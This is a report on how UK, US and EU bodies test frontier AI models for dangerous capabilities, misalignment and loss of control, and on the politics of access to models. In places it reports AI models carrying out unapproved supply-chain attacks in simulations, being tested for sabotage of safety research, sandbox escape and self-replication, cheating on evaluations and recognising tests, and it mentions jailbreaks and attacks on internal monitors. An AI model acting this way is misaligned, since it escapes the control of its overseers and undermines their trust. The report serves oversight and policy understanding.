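# How governments evaluate AI models for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control

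## What governments test AI models for, and which bodies do it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build them test them, and since late 2023 several governments have set up scientific bodies to test them too. One of these, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. The basic tool of all these bodies is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation produces a measurement and does not grant anyone permission to release a model.

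### Dangerous capabilities, misalignment and loss of control

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause grave harm if used, such as attacking a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon. In early 2026, for example, AISI tested how well seven large language models could carry out a long sequence of attack steps on two custom-built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Testers instruct the model to attack in such tests because the concern is that someone who gets hold of it could do the same. They try to draw out the most the model can do by giving it tools, careful prompts and plenty of computing time, which is called elicitation.

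A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. To test for this, evaluators observe what the model does when nobody has told it to do harm. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had approved. Such attacks take much the same skill as those on a cyber range, but these simulations test for misalignment because the model is not told to attack.

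Definitions of misalignment vary a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a system misaligned when it has "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). But testers can observe only a model's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, not its goals, which is a good practical reason for a definition to cover unintended means as well as unintended aims.

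Loss of control is a situation where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. Testers cannot safely stage a full loss of control, so they look for abilities that could contribute to it. AISI built one benchmark, RepliBench, to detect whether a model is acquiring the abilities it would need to copy itself to other machines without human help. Another, SandboxEscapeBench, measures whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) can break out of the sealed computing environment where testers run it.

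Neither benchmark can settle the question alone, because loss of control requires both an ability and a tendency to undermine control. A model that could copy itself to an outside server but never tries to remains under control. So does a model that always tries and fails, though its successor might succeed. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore divides the assessment between a system's control-undermining capabilities and its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses them. Capability tests with full elicitation measure the ability, while propensity tests examine what a model does when it has the chance to misbehave but no instruction to. In April 2026, AISI ran propensity tests to see whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. Such tests are difficult because a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

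The *Singapore Consensus* points out that loss of control could also result from somebody deliberately releasing a highly agentic system. Neither kind of test would catch this, because examining a model doesn't reveal what its owner will decide to do with it.

### Five roles that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about government testing comes from treating five jobs as one. Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in three runs out of ten. The first job is measurement, which produces that figure. The second is setting the threshold, or deciding how high the figure may go before the risk becomes unacceptable. The third is judging whether this particular model exceeds the threshold with the refusal training, filters and monitoring that its developer plans to put around it. The fourth is ordering a stop, which takes legal authority to delay, restrict, suspend or withdraw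 the model. The fifth is investigating how a real attack came about, if one follows.

One agency can do several of these jobs, including both measurement and setting thresholds. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. In AI, these jobs are spread across different bodies, and for some of them no body is clearly responsible.

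AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), mainly do measurement. Official thresholds are not always public. US Executive Order 14409, for example, applies the term "covered frontier model" to a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains difficult to assess when a model would be likely enough to undermine human control to warrant mandatory mitigation. The report adds that even with an agreed threshold, capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed it. More measurement will only partly solve these problems, because they also require judgement. One tool for making that judgement is the safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment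 context.

AISI cannot order a stop. It also has no legal power to make companies share a model, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). CAISSI also relies on voluntary agreements. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does have the legal power to restrict a model.

It is also not settled which body should investigate incidents. In October 2026 AISI published an examination of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during AISI's own testing. In the US, CAISSI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, has published guidance for others on how to prepare for and respond to incidents in training and evaluation.

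### What a tester gets to see

How much a test can reveal depends on what the developer provides. A tester who has only the public product tests it as any customer would use it, with the safeguards on. This is enough to check whether refusals and filters hold up in ordinary use, but because the model is already out, the results come too late to influence the release.

Governments can test a model before deployment if they have access to an early version. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way, and AISI published the results in November and December 2024. The American centre examines unreleased models and works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. However, an early version may differ from the model customers eventually get, and testers can lose access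 to it. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews; Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Testers most need a version of the model without safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to write attack code will score zero on a test of attack skill even if it has the skill, so a refusal is weak evidence of inability. A determined user may still get past the refusal. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's defences across many requests.

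Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they act or answer. For propensity tests, this reasoning is more valuable than a transcript of actions alone. It can help a tester distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act, and it may show that the model recognised the test, while actions alone often leave both unclear. The reasoning is not conclusive, because it may not be a complete account of what produced the action.

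The weights are the model's trained parameters. A tester who holds them can study the model's internal workings and train it further to see whether a safeguard survives. AISI did this kind of work in October 2026 on open-weight protein models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was effective, but that the effect did not necessarily last once someone fine-tuned the model. Testers need no permission to work on an open-weight model. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The weights of a closed model are a company's most closely guarded asset.

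Company records contain information that testers cannot get from a copy of the model, such as how staff use it internally before release, what the company's monitoring systems flagged, and which incidents never became public. AISI has moved closer to this kind of access. In July 2026 it reported early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use, work that gave it access to the companies' defences but not to their files.

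### From Bletchley to the renamings

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. President Biden created the US AI Safety Institute by executive order the same year, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, and in April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, followed with similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In 2025 both the British and US governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute on 14 February. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and the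 institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

The second American renaming has little to do with testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term covers exactly what existing law calls artificial intelligence. Researchers, by contrast, usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. This report still uses "AI", except in proper names.

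Both institutes have also moved closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 the British government broke up the department that had housed AISI and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). CAISSI formally remains in the Commerce Department, but its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

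The two written mandates both put cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons first, but they differ more on misalignment. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the 2025 renaming of the British body a significant departure from its original mandate, while Kyle insisted that the work would stay the same. A ministerial statement ten days after the announcement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The body's later publications support Kyle's account, since RepliBench, the sabotage tests and the Astra simulations all came after the renaming. CAISI's official task list, published by NIST, refers to "demonstrable risks" and mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with foreign adversaries' systems. However,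 CAISI's researchers have also written about models that cheat on evaluations, so its work may be broader than the list.

The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate (*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). The table includes the US Energy Department, although it is not a testing institute, because it has nuclear expertise and takes part in federal evaluations.

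| Body | Parent department | Legal basis | Main risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Cabinet Office | No power to compel access; voluntary cooperation by developers | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; criminal misuse; misalignment; loss of control |
| CAISSI (United States) | Commerce Department, within NIST | Voluntary agreements with developers | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' models |
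| Energy Department (United States) | Itself a department | Coordination with CAISSI; a mandatory test is only a proposal | Nuclear risks |
| AI Office (European Union) | European Commission | EU AI Act | Four systemic risks, including loss of control, which developers must themselves assess |

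## The United Kingdom: expert testing without legal powers

AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. The argument for this arrangement is that a government learns more about frontier models as a trusted expert than as a regulator. The White House's intervention in September 2026 tested this argument.

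### The case for testing without powers

When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he described its staff as scientists who were not politicians and should not be (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He said their work rested on strong partnerships with frontier AI companies, because these partnerships let the government run scientifically informed tests of new capabilities.

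The main benefit of this voluntary approach is early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI works directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use. A company can agree to this without any statutory procedure, and has a reason to, since a flaw is usually cheaper to fix before release than after.

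Supporters also expect companies to be more open with AISI than they would be with a regulator. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" enable AISI to test leading models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A company that reveals a serious flaw to a regulator may give it grounds for a fine or a delay, but revealing the flaw to AISI mainly risks embarrassment. The strongest evidence for this openness is that in July 2026 companies let AISI attack the internal monitors that watch their own models. But openness is hard to measure because outsiders can't see what a company has held back.

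The government was also able to set AISI up quickly. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, took four months to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate frontier risks, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Legislation has been much slower, and waiting for it would have delayed AISI's testing. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out.

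Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with recruiting top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing and with building Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. Recruitment and access probably reinforce each other, because skilled testers want to work where they can examine unreleased models, and companies are more willing to share those models with skilled testers.

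All this is good evidence that AISI has been useful, but much weaker evidence that legal powers would have made it less useful. A regulator can hire good scientists too. AISI built its team in four months, which is a reason not to delay testing until legislation passes, but it doesn't show that legislation would do harm once the testers are in place. Only the claim about candour depends on AISI having no powers, and that claim is the hardest to check.

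### Mandate, department and money

AISI's founding mandate, set in November 2023, was to test new frontier models before and after release for risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The 2025 renaming dropped bias from the list. According to the UK government, AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Loss of control stayed on the list, since Kyle said AISI's tasks included understanding how AI could undermine human control.

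AISI left the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July and is now part of the Cabinet Office, although its website still listed the old department at the end of November. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister also in July, gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that CAISSI receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year.

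In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The £120 million may cover several years, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. Burnham's office later gave a Budget total of £500 million, but that total also covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

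### One model, from the offer of access to publication

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI evaluated in spring 2026, shows how the process works and where it leaves gaps.

Under voluntary agreements, the major companies give AISI access to models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The developer decides which model and version to offer, and how long before release.

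AISI then tests the model. It tested Mythos Preview with simulated multi-step cyber-attacks and capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The testers told the model explicitly what to do and gave it the access it needed, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The model did better when AISI gave it more computing power, so the results probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do with it.

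The AI Security Institute reported in April that the model continued the improvement on the puzzles and did significantly better than earlier models on the simulated attacks. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders of the same danger in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They said AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise, and urged company boards to make cyber security a priority. This is probably the best example of what a government can gain from a tester without legal powers, because ministers could warn potential victims without any authority over the model.

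How a developer can respond to AISI's findings depends on the kind of test. It can't patch a model's skill at hacking as it would a bug, but it can improve the safeguards. AISI looks for ways around the refusals and filters, and the developer can close the gaps before release. DIGIT reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, although every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The companies were also working on their own defences, so it's difficult to say how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

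The last step is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card and chooses how much of AISI's findings to include. AISI guards against a flattering summary mainly by publishing its own account, as it did for Mythos Preview.

AISI makes no decisions about the model at any point in this process. It cannot require a version without safeguards, make a developer wait for the results, or insist on a fix. It also did not intend its trends report, the main public summary of its testing, to make policy recommendations. Narayan is in much the same position. In October he told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but no law required them to comply.

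### The request from Washington

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). This was the first sign that AISI's access to models was under threat. On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also be a source of solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that only the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

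De Zoete addressed the gap in his letter to the parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, but stressed that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". If AISI's job is to tell ministers how fast capabilities are growing, it can do so without testing every model, because a rival's model of similar strength will show the same trend. But testing a range of models is not enough to catch a dangerous model before release, since the dangerous model may be one that AISI did not test.

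On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until a US review. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model, because the companies are American. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's long record of early testing, unless US agencies reviewed earlier models first without delaying the British tests.

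Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the report, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic's earlier blog post about Mythos 5.1 had said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Both companies had reason to take an informal request seriously, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard.

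The British government played the matter down. It said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week proposing that AISI take a leading role in global AI safety. Trump dismissed any worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

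On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, so that American developers could again share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. He also cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

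Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It was longer for Anthropic's newest model, which the company had withheld by 9 September, more than a month before the reported reversal. But AISI never lost access to models in general. It had tested Astra before its release, and ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

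The episode supports both sides of the argument. Persuasion restored access without a new law, as supporters of the voluntary model would expect. But AISI depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies, and it regained access because one minister lobbied successfully, which a different minister might not have done.

Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, proposed in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a law could deal with a developer that sells its model in Britain but refuses to let AISI test it. It would have had less effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to organisations in the US. To force a company to let AISI test such a model, Britain would have to threaten the company's other British business.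 The company would then have to choose between British law and the wishes of the White House, and many companies would probably follow the White House.

### The October measures and the letter to the Prime Minister

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, the government announced security measures. Most are meant to make Britain harder to attack, not to regulate the models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government will now extend this work. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

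Ministers are considering whether the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover AI risks to essential services, including loss of control, and how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government has only promised to consider this, but it may be the most important measure for AISI, because mandatory reporting would provide information that didn't depend on a developer's goodwill. However, the bill mainly concerns essential services and their suppliers, so the duty might fall on the hospitals and utilities that use AI rather than the companies that build it.

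AISI's own assessment soon became much more pessimistic. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which is dated 29 November and which the government published the next day. The letter concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls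 for global action*. They also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported.

Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November and called the situation a tipping point. He then made a series of promises, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.
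- Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would rest on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.
- AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries.
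- The government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

None of these promises would give AISI the power to demand access to a model or stop one. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the arrangement is still voluntary, but with the Prime Minister's backing. An international agreement on independent checks could eventually go further, but it would need the support of the US, whose president has rejected international guardrails.

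The letter is still a point in favour of the British model. AISI's officials gave the head of government an alarming judgement, he repeated it in public within a day, and companies had no chance to contest it in court as they might a regulator's finding. However, Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, says it took a serious cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as well as the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The letter's content also raises a problem for the voluntary model. If safety techniques may not be adequate for the next systems, the government needs to know what it will do when a test goes badly, and for now it can only ask companies to act.

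### How to tell whether voluntary access is holding

The clearest sign that AISI still has access would be that it tests the next flagship model from each leading developer before release, including models first offered only in the US. Anthropic's next model is the most informative case, because Anthropic is the company that skipped AISI. Outsiders could judge this more easily if AISI published a list of the models it received, with their access and release dates. Narayan's assurance that AISI is testing "the latest generation" is too general to show whether a model is missing.

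The quality of AISI's access matters as much as the number of models it receives. AISI could keep receiving every model and still learn less each year if developers sent it versions with the safeguards on or gave it only a few days to test. It would also be a bad sign if AISI's findings came too late for developers to act on before release, or if system cards stopped mentioning its results.

Voluntary access would be failing if another leading developer released a model without involving AISI and gave no reason, or if the White House renewed its request and Narayan could not get it withdrawn. It could also fail less visibly, if AISI kept its access by softening what it publishes. AISI has shown little sign of this recently. In September and October it published unflattering findings about both OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. It would be more worrying if such reports stopped while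 the models kept getting stronger.

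## The United States: voluntary agreements and classified cyber tests

Most of the companies whose models AISI wants to test are American. The US government could therefore bind them by law much more easily than Britain could, but it has chosen not to. The Trump administration holds that developers should submit models for testing voluntarily, that the tests should focus on threats to national security, and that nobody should need a licence to release a model.

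### The administration's case

President Trump signed the main American text on frontier testing, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its opening section (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) attributes the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House had already called dominance in technology a "national security imperative" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (copy posted online by Chiang). According to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. If that is right, a licensing system that slowed American developers could let a less cautious country set those standards.

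The order also makes an argument about defence. A model that is good at finding security holes in software can help an attacker break into a hospital's network, but it can also help the hospital find and fix those holes first. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. While a licensing office held a model back, these defenders would go without it. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because the delay would harm the public as well as the companies.

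Officials also argue that they achieve more by working with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September the Vice President praised this approach over regulation. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has pointed to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. The argument has some merit, because developers usually understand a new model better than any official does. But the comparison with finance is weaker than it might seem, because financial regulators can also punish the firms they cooperate with.

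The argument about competition is stronger against licensing than against compulsory testing, because an official can refuse a licence or take a year to decide. If a developer can voluntarily spare a model for 30 days, a law requiring the same 30 days would hardly slow the developer down. El Cronista reported that some industry leaders have asked Washington for federal regulation, although Trump has ruled it out.

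### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

CAISSI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

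The agreements allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release and to do research with the companies on AI security. They also support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so developers can choose whether to fix the problems testers find. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that companies will share unreleased models even when the law doesn't require it. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were or whether developers changed anything as a result.

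NIST said that developers frequently give models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI. It did not say how often, if ever, developers had declined to do so, or which companies had declined.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where government experts can use knowledge about weapons and network attacks that they can't share with a company. For example, they can ask a model about the step in a process where amateurs usually fail, and judge whether its answer would work. However, outsiders can't check the result, and the developer may learn only part of it.

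Evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The taskforce lets a small centre borrow specialists it couldn't afford to employ. Nothing in NIST's announcement gives the taskforce authority to delay a model's release.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out two weaknesses in the earlier agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every frontier developer. The May 2026 agreements added developers, though Meta is still not one of the five companies, and did little to improve transparency. That same month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making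 CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order creates a separate testing route that covers only a model's cyber capabilities. It gave three members of the Cabinet 60 days to set this up: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cyber-defence agency CISA. The three had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

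Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. "Such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision that a particular model has passed it, or both. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the decision about a particular model. On any of these readings, the NSA's director has the most important role.

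Their other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government also choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

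The 30 days end when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* said the order asks for previews before public release, which is true but less precise. If a developer planned to give a new model to a group of banks in March and to everyone else in June, the government's window would close in March. The banks could then spend the spring using the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had it. The order therefore seems to treat testing mainly as a way to give defenders a head start, and much less as a way to decide whether a model is safe to release.

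This wording may also help explain why the White House asked developers in September to hold new models back from Britain's AISI. If American officials count AISI among the "other trusted partners", the American review has to come first.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model two days before its partners receive it has still taken part. An earlier draft, which Politico published on 22 May, had proposed 90 days. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump had planned to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. A month is probably enough for the agencies to run tests they have already prepared, but it is much less likely to be enough for the developer to fix a serious problem and for the agencies to test the model again.

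The order's section on testing ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Officials therefore cannot use the framework to turn the voluntary review into a licence. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Developers deciding whether to volunteer have reason to consider those powers, since the Commerce Department has used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, as Transformer reported.

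The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for a covered model were too narrow, or the review was too short to reveal the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. The order provided no new money for this work.

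### The framework that the White House did not publish

The administration met the order's deadline of 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the proposal with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Fortune (2026).

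What outsiders know about the framework comes mostly from press reports and from people familiar with the briefing, whose accounts Nolan collected:

- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
- Developers should submit models that are as close as possible to launch, and not early versions.
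- A mixture of administration officials carries out the review, and no single agency is in charge.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail. Axios reported that employees would also have limited access, which seems to include the developer's own staff.

Because the government asks for models close to launch, it tests almost exactly what customers will get. But by then the developer has usually finished training the model, set a launch date and perhaps promised the model to customers, so a serious finding is much harder to act on. It is unclear whether developers also provide a version without safeguards, as they often do for CAISSI.

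CAISI's role in the review is uncertain too. Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but a month later Nolan mentioned only various officials.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the thresholds secret. Foreign governments would learn from a published threshold which capabilities worry American agencies most, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. This doesn't justify withholding the rest, because knowing which agencies review a model or how a developer applies wouldn't help anyone attack a network. The White House seems to accept this distinction, since it has not classified the framework itself.

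People who otherwise disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

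Thierer's criticism is the more damaging to the administration's case, because the administration promised to avoid licensing. Under a written licensing law, a developer would at least know what it had to do and be able to appeal. If a company believes that refusing a secret review could lead to an export ban, it has many of the burdens of a licence without those protections. So far there is little public evidence that the White House has used the framework this way, and publishing the text would make it easier to find out.

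### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Meta and Nvidia are not among the five companies that work with CAISSI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but did not sign the Accord.

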